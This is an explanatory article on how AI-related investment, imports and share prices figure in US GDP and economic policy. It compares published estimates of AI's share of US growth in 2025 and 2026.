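# AI Investment, Share Prices and US Economic Policy: How Much Growth Depends on AI, and Whether AI Shares Move Policy

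## GDP, share indexes and the bodies that set US economic policy

American companies have spent very large sums on artificial intelligence (AI) since 2025. The money has gone to data centers (the buildings full of computers that train and run AI systems), the servers and networking gear inside them, power, and software. Enthusiasm about AI has also lifted the stock market, making shareholders richer. Economists disagree about how much US economic growth depends on the spending and the share gains. They also disagree about whether officials in Washington now take AI share prices into account when they set economic policy.

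AI can add to growth directly, when a company builds a data center, and indirectly, when a rise in share prices leads shareholders to spend more. The policy question is whether AI share prices influence the Federal Reserve (the US central bank), the president and Congress.

Share prices link the economy's dependence on AI to economic policy. Wiseman (2026), in *US economy grew a solid 2.2% in the second quarter*, quotes Michael Pearce, chief US economist at the forecasting firm Oxford Economics, who called the economy "increasingly reliant on AI gains" and on the spending power those gains give to richer households. If Pearce is right, a steep fall in AI shares would slow the economy, and officials would have reason to respond even if they didn't care about shareholders. Investors who expect that response have more reason to pay high prices for the shares, and high share prices make it easier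 for companies to raise money for more data centers.

Growth figures also have a political use. On October 29, 2026, days before the midterm elections, the government reported that business investment had grown at its fastest pace since 2020, and that spending on computers and related equipment had risen at an annual rate of 37.4%. *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) quotes President Trump as telling reporters on his way to a rally, "The country is doing unbelievably well."

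### What GDP counts

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of the goods and services a country produces, less the value of those it uses up in production. That is the definition in FRED's *Real Gross Domestic Product* (2026), a data series from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. The subtraction prevents double counting: the steel in a car counts once, as part of the car. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), the Commerce Department agency that compiles the US figures, reaches the total by adding up what buyers spend on finished products:

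$$\text{GDP} = C + I + G + X - M$$

C is consumer spending, about 70% of the US economy. I is private investment, which covers business buildings, equipment and software, new housing, and changes in inventories (firms' stocks of unsold goods). Buying shares does not count as investment in this sense. G is what governments buy, from teachers' work to fighter jets. It excludes transfers such as Social Security pensions, which count in C when recipients spend them. X is exports, and M is imports, which BEA subtracts because the other four terms already include spending on foreign products. A private company's new data center counts mainly in I.

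Nominal GDP adds all this up at current prices. Real GDP removes the effect of price changes, and "growth" on its own nearly always means growth in real GDP. In the third quarter of 2026, nominal GDP rose at a 6.2% annual rate and real GDP at 4.3%, according to BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). Higher prices account for the 1.9-point difference.

US quarterly figures are annualized, meaning that they express a quarter's growth as if it continued for a year. If GDP grows by a fraction *g* in one quarter, the annualized rate is

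$$(1+g)^4 - 1$$

The economy grew about 1.1% between spring and summer, which is 4.3% at an annual rate. BEA's *GDP (Advance Estimate), 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) gives its earlier figure for the same quarter both ways, as 3.4% at an annual rate and 0.8% at a quarterly rate. Many other countries headline the quarterly rate, so comparing headline figures can make US growth look about four times as fast as it is.

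A category's contribution to growth is the number of percentage points of GDP growth due to it. Suppose an economy produces $1,000 billion in a quarter, with C at 680, I at 180, G at 170, X at 110 and M at 140. In the next quarter, C rises to 684, I to 186 and M to 143, while G, X and prices stay the same. GDP rises to $1,007 billion, an increase of 0.7%, or 2.8% annualized. Dividing each change by the starting GDP gives the contributions, which are 0.4 points from consumers, 0.6 from investment and −0.3 from imports, for a total of 0.7.

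A category's contribution to GDP growth therefore depends on its size as well as how fast it grows. In the first estimate for the third quarter of 2026, consumer spending grew 3.8% and contributed 2.5 percentage points, while trade subtracted 3.3 points (Brown, 2026, *U.S. economy races ahead with 3.4% growth in third quarter*). Since GDP grew 3.4%, private investment (including inventories) and government spending together must have added about 4.2 points.

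News reports often divide a contribution by total growth to get a share of growth. In the invented economy above, investment accounts for 0.6 of the 0.7 percentage points of growth, or 86%. Consumer spending accounts for 57%, and the two shares add up to more than 100% because imports subtract from growth. If consumer spending fell by $2 billion instead of rising by $4 billion, GDP would grow only 0.1% and investment's share would jump to 600%, even though companies invested the same amount. Shares of growth mean little when growth is near zero, as it was in the US in two quarters of 2025.

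Economists also watch a narrower total that BEA publishes as "real final sales to private domestic purchasers". It consists of consumer spending plus private fixed investment, leaving out government, inventories and trade. Chinn (2026), in *Upward Revision in GDP, “Core GDP”*, calls it core GDP. The omitted categories swing from quarter to quarter, so core GDP often gives a steadier reading of private demand. But because it measures what Americans buy rather than what they produce, an imported server adds its full price to core GDP. This makes an investment boom that relies on foreign chips look larger than its contribution to US production.

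### Share prices and indexes

A share is a piece of ownership in a company, and its price is what a buyer and a seller last agreed on. That price depends mostly on the profits investors expect over many years, and on interest rates, which affect how much future profits are worth today. A company's market value, or capitalization, is its share price times its number of shares.

A share index combines the share prices of many companies into one number to track the market as a whole. The S&P 500 covers about 500 large US companies. The Nasdaq Composite covers nearly all the shares on the Nasdaq exchange, where many technology companies list. Both are capitalization-weighted, meaning that each company counts in proportion to its market value, so a few very large companies can move the index even when most other share prices barely change. Politicians also quote the older Dow Jones Industrial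 Average, which weights 30 companies by the price of a single share, although this method makes little economic sense.

Share prices and indexes are not part of GDP. When one investor sells a share to another, only the broker's fee counts toward GDP, because nothing else has been produced. A rise in the share's price makes its owner wealthier without adding to output. When a company sells new shares to pay for a data center, the investment counts toward GDP only once construction starts or the equipment arrives.

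BEA also measures the economy by adding up incomes, including wages and corporate profits. The total, gross domestic income, would equal GDP if the data were perfect. BEA reported that profits from current production rose by $206.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, after rising by $384.0 billion in the second. These figures exclude a company's gains from rises in the price of shares it owns. They also cover only profits already earned, whereas share prices reflect investors' expectations of future profits.

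Share prices can still affect GDP by changing how much households spend and how cheaply companies can raise money. They are also available sooner than any official statistic. A share index changes by the second on a trading day, while the first GDP estimate comes out about a month after the quarter ends, and BEA may revise it for years. Officials who want to know how the economy is doing today may therefore be tempted to rely on the index.

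### Who sets policy

The Federal Reserve, or Fed, sets short-term interest rates. Its Federal Open Market Committee has twelve votes when all seats are full: seven for the governors in Washington, one for the president of the New York Fed, and four that rotate among the presidents of the other eleven regional banks. The committee holds eight scheduled meetings a year and votes on a target range for the federal funds rate, the rate at which banks lend to each other overnight. Rates on business loans, bonds and mortgages tend to move in the same direction, though not always by the same amount. Higher rates discourage borrowing and spending, which slows price rises and, if the Fed raises rates far enough, leads to job losses, while lower rates have the opposite effects.

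In 1977 Congress gave the Fed three goals in law: maximum employment, stable prices and moderate long-term interest rates. The Fed generally treats the third as a by-product of stable prices, which it interprets as inflation of 2% a year on the personal consumption expenditures (PCE) price index. That index rose 3.8% in the year to October 2026, well above the goal (Brown, 2026, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*).

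Share prices are not among these goals, but the law does not require the Fed to ignore them. If a market fall looks likely to reduce spending and jobs, the employment goal is a reason to lower rates. A boom that pushes up spending and inflation is a reason to raise them. The law does not support cutting rates simply to spare shareholders a loss, but outsiders may not be able to tell whether a cut was meant to protect jobs or share prices.

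Congress passes tax and spending laws, which the president signs or vetoes. Congress also sets the outlines of regulation by statute, and agencies, most of them under the president, write the detailed rules. The Constitution gives Congress the power to impose tariffs, which are taxes on imports, but Congress has passed several laws that let the president impose them in particular circumstances. In February 2026 the Supreme Court held that certain tariffs under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act were unlawful and obliged the government to refund the businesses affected, according to a BEA release reprinted in *GDP increases in the first quarter of 2026* (2026), an article in the trade magazine tEDmag.

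The president and Congress have no mandate as specific as the Fed's. The Employment Act of 1946 commits the federal government to promoting employment, production and purchasing power, but so broadly that almost any economic policy fits. A president may give a share index as much weight as he likes. He can also act on it quickly by announcing or suspending a tariff in a day, while a tax bill usually takes months. The president and Congress influence interest rates only indirectly. The president nominates the Fed's governors and chair, the Senate confirms them, and Congress can amend the Fed's goals.

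### Growth from early 2025 to the third quarter of 2026

BEA normally publishes three estimates of each quarter's GDP, about a month apart, as fuller data come in. Each fall it also revises several years of figures using more complete source data and better methods, as it explained in August (BEA 2026). The 2026 update came out on September 30 and covered the first quarter of 2021 through the first quarter of 2026, according to BEA's *Information on 2026 Annual Updates* (2026). The table compares the latest figures, from BEA's releases and Brown's November 25 chart of BEA data, with earlier official figures.

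| Quarter | Latest estimate of real GDP growth (annualized) | Earlier official figure |
|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | 0.1% | −0.6% (as of June 25, 2026) |
| Q2 2025 | 4.0% | 3.8% (as of June 25, 2026) |
| Q3 2025 | – | 4.4% (as of June 25, 2026) |
| Q4 2025 | 0.2% | 0.5% (as of June 25, 2026) |
| Q1 2026 | 2.5% | 2.1% (as of June 25, 2026) |
| Q2 2026 | 2.2% | 1.5% (August 26, 2026) |
| Q3 2026 | 4.3% | 3.4% (October 29, 2026) |

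The figure for the third quarter of 2025 predates the annual update. The updated figure is probably not much lower, because Rainey described the 3.4% growth first reported for the third quarter of 2026 as the fastest in a year.

Changes of this size are not unusual. In February 2026, BEA (2026) first estimated growth in the last quarter of 2025 at 1.4%, then lowered it to 0.5% and later to 0.2%. It raised its figure for the first quarter of 2026 from 1.6% in May to 2.1% in June and 2.5% in September. In its third estimate for the second quarter, BEA added 0.7 points (*GDP (Third Estimate), Industries, Corporate Profits, State GDP, and State Personal Income*, 2026). Wiseman noted that economists had expected little or no change.

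The revision of November 25, 2026 raised third-quarter growth from 3.4% to 4.3%. Brown attributes the increase to stronger consumer spending and to business investment driven by the AI buildout, including investment in software. BEA raised nominal growth by 0.6 points, from 5.6% to 6.2%, so about a third of the 0.9-point increase in real growth came from a lower estimate of inflation. Real gross domestic income grew 4.4%, which supports the new figure.

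Core GDP has accelerated more sharply than GDP. It grew at 1.8% in the first quarter of 2026, 4.6% in the second and 5.8% in the third, revised up from a first estimate of 4.9%. By the middle of the year, demand from American households and companies was therefore growing much faster than American production, and imports filled part of the gap. The pace may not last. Chinn reported early estimates of 2.9% fourth-quarter growth for both GDP and core GDP, and inflation-adjusted consumer spending stalled in October.

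The revisions can change the share of growth attributed to AI. Studies written before September 30, 2026 use the older figures for 2025, in which the economy shrank at a 0.6% rate in the first quarter. It now appears to have grown very slightly. For the first half of 2025, the older figures imply annualized growth of about 1.6%, and the current ones about 2.0%. If a study found that AI-related investment contributed one percentage point over that half-year, that would be a little over 60% of growth on the older figures and about half on the current ones. The contribution may also have changed, because BEA revised investment too. BEA's next estimate for the third quarter of 2026 is due on December 23.

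## How AI spending enters GDP and what imports take away

The US national accounts have no product category for AI alone. Their detailed tables separate three types of powered circular saw blade, as three Bureau of Economic Analysis economists, Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak (2026), point out in *Measuring AI's direct contribution to US GDP*, but chips, software, computer services and research all sit in categories that mix AI with other uses. Estimates of AI's part in growth disagree partly because anyone making them has to choose which categories to include and how much of each to count.

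### One data center in the accounts

Most of what a company spends on a data center counts as private fixed investment, which is part of the investment component of GDP. BEA's *Private Fixed Investment* (2019) limits this category to produced assets that a business uses repeatedly for more than a year. That excludes land, which is not produced, and the electricity that the servers consume, which is a running cost.

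A data center's building counts as investment in structures. In September 2025, BEA (2025) gave data centers their own line within the office buildings category. The line covers all private data centers, including those that host ordinary websites and company databases. Wiring and cooling systems built into the structure generally count as part of it. If an electric utility builds a power plant to serve the site, the plant counts under power facilities, along with everything utilities build for other customers.

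GDP statistics count servers, the most expensive part of an AI data center, as "computers and peripheral equipment", the same category as office laptops. Much of the gear that connects the servers falls under communication equipment, alongside mobile phone and broadcasting equipment.

Software counts as an intellectual property product, whether a company buys it or writes it in-house. It is probably the category with the most non-AI spending. Apricitas' *America's $1T AI Gamble* puts software investment at more than $750 billion a year, well over twice the figure for computers, and businesses were spending heavily on software long before the AI boom. Training an AI model can also count as investment in intellectual property, because BEA treats research and development (R&D) as such.

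### The size of AI-related investment

One way to exclude ordinary computers is to assume that spending on them would have kept to its earlier trend. In *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP*, written for the research organization Epoch AI, Juniewicz (2026) projected the 2015–2022 trend in computers' share of GDP forward and attributed everything above it to AI. She then added data center construction and an estimate for networking equipment. On this measure, AI accounted for about 0.8% of GDP in the first quarter of 2026.

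The method understates AI spending if companies have cut back on ordinary computers to pay for AI, and overstates it if they have bought more laptops than the trend implied. Soto, Thieu and Allen, economists at the Federal Reserve Board, warn in their note *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (2026) that such estimates may become less reliable over time as other trends affect the category. Still, the rise is too steep for the choice of trend to matter much. Investment in computers and peripheral equipment rose from an annual rate of $148 billion in early 2023 to $406 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to BEA figures on FRED that predate the September 2026 revision.

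Other analysts start from capital expenditure (capex), the amount companies report spending on long-lived assets such as buildings and servers. They look mainly at the hyperscalers, the largest owners of data centers, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta. *The Growth Impulse from the Data Center Boom* (Klein, 2026) puts capex for those four and Oracle at about $150 billion in the first quarter of 2026, or about 2% of US GDP. But that total includes land, and much of the money goes abroad. Microsoft, for example, said only that "more than half" of its planned $80 billion for fiscal 2025 would be spent in the US. Capex also includes assets that have little to do with AI. Soto and colleagues note that servers and networking equipment made up only about a third of Amazon's gross property and equipment at the end of 2025, since Amazon also owns many warehouses.

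The widest measures include all software. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, put technology investment at about 4% of GDP.

| What the measure includes | Share of US GDP | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Data center construction, networking and above-trend computers (Juniewicz) | 0.8% | Q1 2026 |
| All computing infrastructure (Juniewicz) | 1.5% | Q1 2026 |
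| Capex of five cloud companies, including spending abroad (Klein) | 2% | Q1 2026 |
| Information processing equipment and all software (Carpinelli and colleagues) | 4% | 2025 |

AI spending is large by historical standards, even on a fairly narrow measure. Hyperscaler capex was 1.4% of GDP in 2025, compared with peaks of 1.2% for the telecom boom of the late 1990s and 6.6% for the housing boom in 2005, according to *The AI Capex Boom Is Building Twice as Fast as the Housing Boom* (Slok, 2026). Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, reports that analysts expect hyperscaler capex of about 3% of GDP a year from 2027 to 2029.

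### Why BEA subtracts imports

Investment includes foreign-made equipment at its full price, and subtracting imports takes that foreign production back out.

Carpinelli and colleagues at the Bank of Italy estimate that a modern data center costs $4.5 million per server rack, a cabinet containing 72 AI chips from Nvidia, the leading American designer of such chips. The rack itself costs $3 million, and the rest pays for the building, electrical systems, cooling, land and other items. The table shows what happens to GDP if the rack comes from Mexico and if an American factory makes it entirely from American parts. In both cases, everything else comes from the US, and the $120,000 for land is treated as investment for simplicity, although it doesn't count as investment in GDP.

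| $ million | Imported rack | US-made rack |
|---|---|---|
| Investment | +4.5 | +4.5 |
| Less imports | −3.0 | 0 |
| **GDP** | **+1.5** | **+4.5** |

The imported rack has no net effect on GDP, because it adds $3 million to investment and $3 million to imports, which are subtracted. The $1.5 million that the project adds to GDP is the American construction and electrical work. If the company canceled the whole project, imports would fall by $3 million, but GDP would also fall by $1.5 million. News reports that imports "dragged down" growth are therefore easy to misread. Subtracting imports corrects an investment figure that overstates US production because it includes equipment made abroad.

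A fully American rack is hypothetical, because manufacturers in Taiwan and South Korea make most of the advanced chips. Companies in Asia, Mexico and the US assemble the servers. If an American factory assembled the rack using $2 million of foreign chips, the data center would add $2.5 million to GDP. The $1.5 million figure for an imported rack is probably also too high, because some of the electrical and cooling equipment comes from abroad.

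In *Trade in AI-Related Products*, Waugh (2026) used a language model to sort the detailed product codes in US trade data and found that products used to build and run AI infrastructure made up 23% of US imports in 2025. Imports of these products had grown by 73% since 2023, while all other imports had grown by 3%. Computer hardware accounts for roughly half of the AI-related total, according to Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP*, and the rest includes electrical equipment, networking gear and cooling systems.

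Some parts cross the border more than once. A company may import chips from Asia, send them to Mexico for assembly into servers, and then import the servers at a much higher price. Subtracting only the imports would deduct the chips' value twice, so careful estimates subtract net imports (imports minus exports).

Subtracting server imports from fixed investment alone can also misstate the timing of AI's contribution to GDP. If a server arrives in December and its owner installs it in February, it first counts as an addition to inventories, which offsets the import in the fourth quarter. Total GDP is correct, but this method makes AI's contribution look too small in the fourth quarter and too large in the first.

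Growth also depends on the change in spending. A company that installs 1,000 racks every quarter keeps GDP higher than it would otherwise be, but adds nothing to growth after the first quarter. AI-related investment keeps contributing to growth only if companies spend more each quarter than they did the quarter before.

### How Federal Reserve economists net out imports

Soto and colleagues combine four investment categories: software, data centers, power facilities, and computers and peripheral equipment. They then add net exports of computers, peripherals and parts, which are usually negative. For each category the contribution to annualized GDP growth is approximately

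$$C \approx 100 \times \frac{N_{t-1}}{\text{GDP}_{t-1}} \times 4 \times \left(\frac{R_t}{R_{t-1}}-1\right)$$

N is the category's spending at current prices, GDP is also at current prices, R is the category's spending adjusted for inflation, and *t* is the quarter. A category that makes up 1.2% of GDP and grows 8% in a quarter contributes about 0.38 percentage points. The full formula adds a small second term for compounding over four quarters.

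Trade needs an extra step because some imported computers are laptops for households. Those belong with consumer spending, and subtracting them from AI investment would remove too much. The trade data don't separate the two uses, so Soto and colleagues multiply the computer trade figures by a weight:

$$w = \frac{\text{capital goods}}{\text{capital goods} + \text{consumer goods}}$$

The weight is the share of capital goods in the combined total of capital goods except vehicles and consumer goods except food and vehicles, calculated separately for imports and exports. Suppose that computer imports equal 1.5% of GDP and grow 10% in a quarter. Without the weight, this increase would subtract 0.6 points from annualized growth. If capital goods account for 60% of imports in the two groups, the weighted calculation subtracts 0.36 points.

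This weight is probably too low for the current boom. It reflects a broad mix of goods, including machinery, clothing and medicines, while the recent growth in computer imports has come mostly from servers. Epoch AI found that investment in computers since mid-2023 has closely tracked net imports in the trade categories that cover AI chips and servers. If nearly all the extra imports are going into data centers, the calculation should subtract nearly all of them. It leaves out imports of networking, electrical and cooling equipment, which also makes the net contribution look larger.

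Soto and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Economists have no agreed way to identify AI investment in the national statistics. Power facilities include much that is unrelated to AI, and leaving out communication equipment misses some data center spending. The method also cannot measure any effect of AI on productivity. A further limit, beyond those they acknowledge, is that the method counts all software, so a surge in spending on accounting programs, for example, would appear as an AI contribution.

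Their net figure varies widely, from 0.14 points in the last quarter of 2025 to 0.73 in the first quarter of 2026, on data from before the September revision. Delays between the arrival and installation of servers may explain part of the difference. Chinn makes a simpler calculation in Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026). He compares investment in computers and software with imports of computers and semiconductors, and finds that the two roughly canceled out in the third quarter of 2026. He stresses that this is an accounting calculation. The spending's effect on the economy depends on how much further activity it sets off, which may be little for equipment that American factories could not have supplied anyway.

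### The services a data center sells

A data center is built once, but its services can be sold for years. Carpinelli and colleagues argue that these sales could soon add as much to GDP as the investment did, though that depends on who buys the services.

A sale to a final user adds to GDP directly. A household's subscription to ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, counts as consumer spending. Computing power counts as government spending if the Defense Department buys it, and as an export if a foreign company rents it from a data center in the US. If an AI company rents servers to train a new model, the cost can count as R&D investment.

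AI services sold to a company that uses them to make something else do not add to GDP directly. Suppose a carmaker buys $1 million of AI services from a cloud company and sells the same number of cars at the same prices. The cloud company has produced $1 million more, but the carmaker's value added, its sales minus what it buys from other companies, is $1 million lower. GDP rises only if AI helps the carmaker produce more or better cars, or frees workers who then produce something elsewhere. That gain would appear in the accounts as more cars or other output, not as a result of AI.

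No one has good data on how sales divide between these uses. Carpinelli and colleagues assume that a large share goes to final users, because companies outside the AI industry have only begun to adopt the technology. Korinek and McKelvey (2026) instead argue in *Measuring the AI Economy* that standard accounting treats most AI production as an intermediate input. Their own estimates for 2025 suggest something in between, with about $110 billion spent on computing for training and research and about $164 billion in revenue from AI services. If all the training counted as investment, 40% of the combined total would go to final use, even before adding household subscriptions and exports. But they had to assume that companies split their computing equally between training and serving customers, and BEA will record training as investment only if companies report it as R&D. The use of free chatbots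 adds nothing to consumer spending.

The claim that services could match investment also depends on how fast a data center earns back its cost. In October 2025, cloud companies quoted rents equivalent to $6.6 million to $10.1 million a year for a rack of 72 Nvidia chips. Running costs were about $190,000 a year. At those rents, a rack in constant use would earn back its $4.5 million cost in five to nine months. Carpinelli and colleagues put the figure at about a year, which leaves room for overheads, idle time, failed chips and discounts.

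That margin is not very wide. The quoted rents are for customers who rent on demand, while big customers sign long contracts at lower prices. At 80% use and a 30% discount on the lowest quoted rent, the rack pays for itself in about 15 months. At 60% use and a 50% discount, it takes two and a half years, and if the rent also halved every year, the rack would never earn back its cost. The calculation therefore applies to a period when computing is scarce. It held up reasonably well in the following months, since Korinek and McKelvey were still reporting rising prices for computing in May 2026. But much more capacity is coming, and nobody knows what it will rent for. The speed at which the chips lose value also matters, especially for company profits.

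Korinek and McKelvey's national estimate provides only weak support for the payback claim. They value all the AI computing done in the US in 2025 at $219 billion, which is of the same order as a year of AI-related investment. But they estimated hours of chip use from electricity consumption and multiplied by a rental price, so the figure includes computing that companies did for themselves and never sold. They used the lowest contract rates they could find, which makes the figure more cautious than one based on quoted on-demand prices.

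The effect on GDP could still be large. The imported rack added $1.5 million to GDP once. At 80% use and a 30% discount, it would bring in about $3.7 million a year. If half of that came from final users, the rack would directly add about $1.9 million to GDP each year it operates. Some of this would replace other spending, since a household that pays for a chatbot has less money for other things.

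### Gaps in the statistics

BEA's method misses most of the profit on chips that American companies design at home but have foreign companies make. Epoch AI's *The Nvidia-sized hole in US GDP statistics* (2026) illustrates the problem with an invented example. Nvidia pays foreign manufacturers $10,000 for a chip and sells it, still abroad, to a foreign server maker for $40,000. The server maker charges an American data center $50,000. Nvidia has added $30,000 of value in the US, so GDP ought to rise by that amount. But BEA records $50,000 of investment and $50,000 of imports, with no export, so GDP does not rise.

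The $30,000 doesn't fit any of BEA's export categories. Customs forms cover only goods that cross the US border, and this chip was sold before it crossed. Nvidia doesn't charge its manufacturers for using its designs, so there is no export of intellectual property either. BEA has a category for goods that American companies buy and resell abroad, but it covers only goods resold unchanged, and Nvidia's chips are packaged and tested in between. The problem is smaller for iPhones, because Apple imports them at roughly what it pays the manufacturer and adds its markup in the US, where BEA counts it.

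In August 2026 Epoch AI estimated that this gap had lowered measured US growth by about 0.3 percentage points over the previous year. It used Nvidia's US operating profit as a stand-in for the missing value, which is reasonable but inexact because some chips may enter the country at cost. If 60% of the $3 million rack's price were also American value added, as in the invented example, the data center would add $3.3 million to GDP instead of $1.5 million.

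Other countries treat such chips differently. CTech reported that Israel, where Nvidia has a large development operation, counts the value added there as exports even when the chips never enter the country. International guidelines from 2025 also call for recording sales like Nvidia's as exports. BEA told Epoch AI that it lacks the data to do this, and it took five years to carry out its last major change of guidelines.

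The profits missing from GDP appear in gross domestic income, but that measure has its own errors. It was 0.9% below GDP in the first quarter of 2026, even though Nvidia's profits alone should have put it above.

Misclassifying servers would distort GDP more per dollar. Carpinelli and colleagues warn that statisticians may sometimes treat AI servers as an input that a company uses up rather than as long-lived equipment. BEA would then subtract the import from GDP without adding the matching investment. In the rack example, it would record $1.5 million of investment and $3 million of imports, so a data center that raised US production by $1.5 million would appear to lower it by the same amount. No one has published a reliable figure for how often this happens. Goldman Sachs analysts estimated that AI had added about $160 billion to the US economy since 2022, of which official GDP included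 only $45 billion (reported in Fortune, 2025).

Fast-changing prices make real growth harder to measure. If a new chip costs the same as last year's and does twice the work, statisticians ought to record a fall in price and a rise in real investment. Yet BEA's price index for computers rose slightly, from 101.4 in 2022 to 103.7 in 2025, even though AI chips improved enormously (FRED, *Private fixed investment, chained price index*, 2026). More recently, shortages have pushed prices up. *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* (Baker, 2026) cites a 13.1% annual rate of increase for computers and related equipment in the third quarter of 2026. Errors in measuring prices largely cancel out for imported servers, provided BEA makes the same error in investment and in imports. They matter more for software, data center buildings and AI services, which the US mostly produces itself.

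The possible error is large for AI services. Korinek and McKelvey tracked the lowest price at which customers could buy a given level of AI performance and found that it fell by about 94% a year, after allowing for the growing length of AI responses. On that basis, the real output of AI grew more than 2,000% a year in 2024 and 2025, while spending on computing grew a little over 140%. If the whole improvement had passed into final products, it would have added 2 percentage points to US growth in 2024 and 4 in 2025. They offer this as an upper bound and do not think mismeasurement has yet changed the headline figures much. Test scores are an uncertain guide to economic value, and a company's output may barely change if it uses a much better model to write the same emails.

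Leasing affects capex figures more than GDP. Hyperscalers increasingly rent data centers from developers, so Soto and colleagues warn that the hyperscalers' reported capex could understate AI spending by a growing margin. BEA still counts these data centers in GDP, because the developers' spending is also private investment. Estimates that add up the capex of a few technology companies leave out that spending, and they may hide part of a slowdown or a boom if the companies switch between building and renting.

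## Estimates of AI's share of US growth, from almost zero to two-thirds

Published estimates of AI's contribution to US growth since 2025 run from "basically zero" to about two-thirds of the total, though one well-known figure is 92%. The estimates differ mainly because only some analysts subtract imported equipment. The rest of the difference comes from which categories they count as AI, which months they cover and how fast the whole economy was growing at the time.

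### From 92% to zero in 2025

The 92% figure comes from Jason Furman, a Harvard economist. In a post quoted in Tom's Guide's *AI contributed 'basically zero' to the US economy last year*, he calculated that investment in information processing equipment and software was 4% of GDP but accounted for 92% of GDP growth in the first half of 2025. The rest of GDP grew at an annual rate of 0.1%.

Furman did not subtract imports, and his categories cover technology in general. Knightley (2026), in *How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?*, a note for the bank ING, points out that information processing equipment includes photocopiers and medical instruments. People who repeated Furman's number often treated all of this technology as AI. For example, an article in the Richmond Fed's magazine credited nearly 92% of growth to "AI investments".

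Carpinelli and colleagues at the Bank of Italy cite similar calculations by two Wall Street firms for the same half-year. J.P. Morgan estimated that AI-related capital expenditure contributed 1.1 percentage points to growth, "outpacing the US consumer". Consumer spending contributed an average of 1.05 points (0.4 in the first quarter and 1.7 in the second), so AI's contribution was only slightly larger, even before subtracting imports. Evercore ISI, an investment bank's research arm, found that AI investment made up 70% of growth before subtracting imports and roughly 20% after.

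Rubinton and Patro (2026), economists at the St. Louis Fed, counted more categories over a longer period in *Tracking AI's Contribution to GDP Growth*. They included research and development (R&D) and data center construction as well as information processing equipment and software, according to Wells (2026), in *Will AI Investments Pay Off?*. R&D is a very broad category that includes drug companies' laboratories. Together, these categories contributed 0.97 percentage points to growth in the first three quarters of 2025, compared with 0.81 points for information technology in 2000, near the peak of the dot-com boom (Peerlabs, *Signal Briefing / SB-2026-009*, 2026).

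News reports usually quote the St. Louis estimate as a share of growth. Gizmodo gives it as 39% for the third quarter of 2025, but that figure appears to cover the first three quarters. GDP growth averaged 2.5% over those quarters, and the estimated contribution of 0.97 percentage points is 39% of that. The economy grew 4.4% in the third quarter alone, so a 39% share would have required a contribution of 1.7 points. Technology investment grew at an annual rate of only 5.4% that quarter, far too slowly to contribute that much.

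Subtracting imports lowers the estimates a lot. Carpinelli and colleagues found that technology investment, less technology imports, contributed almost 0.3 percentage points to growth in the first quarter of 2025, 0.6 in the second and 0.2 in the third. They describe this as around 20% of growth over the nine months, although their quarterly figures imply closer to 15%. Oliver Allen of the forecasting firm Pantheon Macroeconomics told Fortune (2026) that AI-related sectors had provided 0.3 points of the 2.5% average growth in the same period.

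Estimates for the whole of 2025 are similar. Joseph Politano, who writes the economics newsletter Apricitas, estimated about 0.2 points, according to Particle.news' *Goldman Sachs Says AI Spending Added Basically Nothing to 2025 U.S. GDP*. Oxford Economics' *US AI Tracker* (2026) puts the boost at 0.4 points "through various channels", which may cover more than investment. Growth averaged a little over 2% that year, so these estimates are between a tenth and a fifth of it.

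Goldman Sachs's chief economist, Jan Hatzius, gave a still lower estimate in early 2026, saying that AI investment had contributed "basically zero" to growth in 2025 because imports had offset it. "We don't actually view AI investment as strongly growth positive," he said, as quoted by Tom's Hardware. Morningstar's *5 myths about AI's economic impact, and what the data actually shows* describes this view as perhaps the consensus "among more sophisticated observers", but argues that it is incomplete.

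Hatzius's estimate is close to the other net estimates, since the difference between zero and 0.2 points is smaller than most of BEA's revisions to a single quarter's growth. Goldman's own analysts had estimated in September 2025 that AI was adding about 0.1 points a year to official GDP growth, and about 0.3 points after correcting for production that the statistics miss, according to Fortune. Much of the apparent disagreement between Furman and Hatzius is about imports, because Furman measured what American companies bought, while Hatzius measured only the part produced in the United States.

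### Less agreement in 2026

The most carefully documented estimate for 2026 is a Federal Reserve staff calculation by Soto and colleagues. It counts software, computers, data centers and power facilities, and subtracts part of computer imports. They estimate that AI contributed 0.73 percentage points to first-quarter growth, which BEA put at 2.1%. Axios reported that the 0.73 points is what remains after subtracting 0.45 points for imports.

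Forecasting firms expected less. In February, Oxford Economics predicted that AI would add about as much to growth in 2026 as in 2025. In May, Pantheon Macroeconomics put the direct boost at only around 0.2 points, arguing that much technology spending is unrelated to AI and much of it goes on imports.

ING's Knightley estimated that all information processing equipment, software and data centers accounted for 50.2% of US growth in the year to the second quarter of 2026. Counting only computers and software reduced the share to 44%, and subtracting net imports of computers and chips reduced it to 36%. After a small allowance for technology spending unrelated to AI, he concluded that AI accounts for around a third of growth.

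In November 2026 the investment firm Apollo published a much higher estimate. In *AI Spending Powers 65% of GDP Growth*, it attributed about 1.3 points of the roughly 2% cumulative growth over the latest three quarters to AI investment, led by software and computers. A few days later, Chinn published his calculation on Econbrowser, in which AI-related investment and imports roughly canceled out in the third quarter.

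| Estimate | Period | What it counts | Imports subtracted? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Furman | First half of 2025 | Information processing equipment and software | No | 92% of growth |
| Rubinton and Patro (St. Louis Fed) | Q1–Q3 2025 | The same, plus R&D and data centers | No | 0.97 points, or 39% |
| Carpinelli and colleagues (Bank of Italy) | Q1–Q3 2025 | Information processing equipment and software | Yes | About 20% |
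| Politano | 2025 | AI investment | Yes | 0.2 points |
| Goldman Sachs (investment bank) | 2025 | AI investment | Yes | "Basically zero" |
| Oxford Economics (forecasting firm) | 2025, with a similar forecast for 2026 | AI spending, various channels | Unclear | 0.4 points |
| Soto and colleagues (Federal Reserve Board) | Q1 2026 | Software, computers, data centers and power | In part | 0.73 of 2.1 points, or 35% |
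| Knightley (ING, a bank) | Year to Q2 2026 | Computers and software | No | 44% |
| Knightley (ING, a bank) | Year to Q2 2026 | Computers and software | Yes | 36% |
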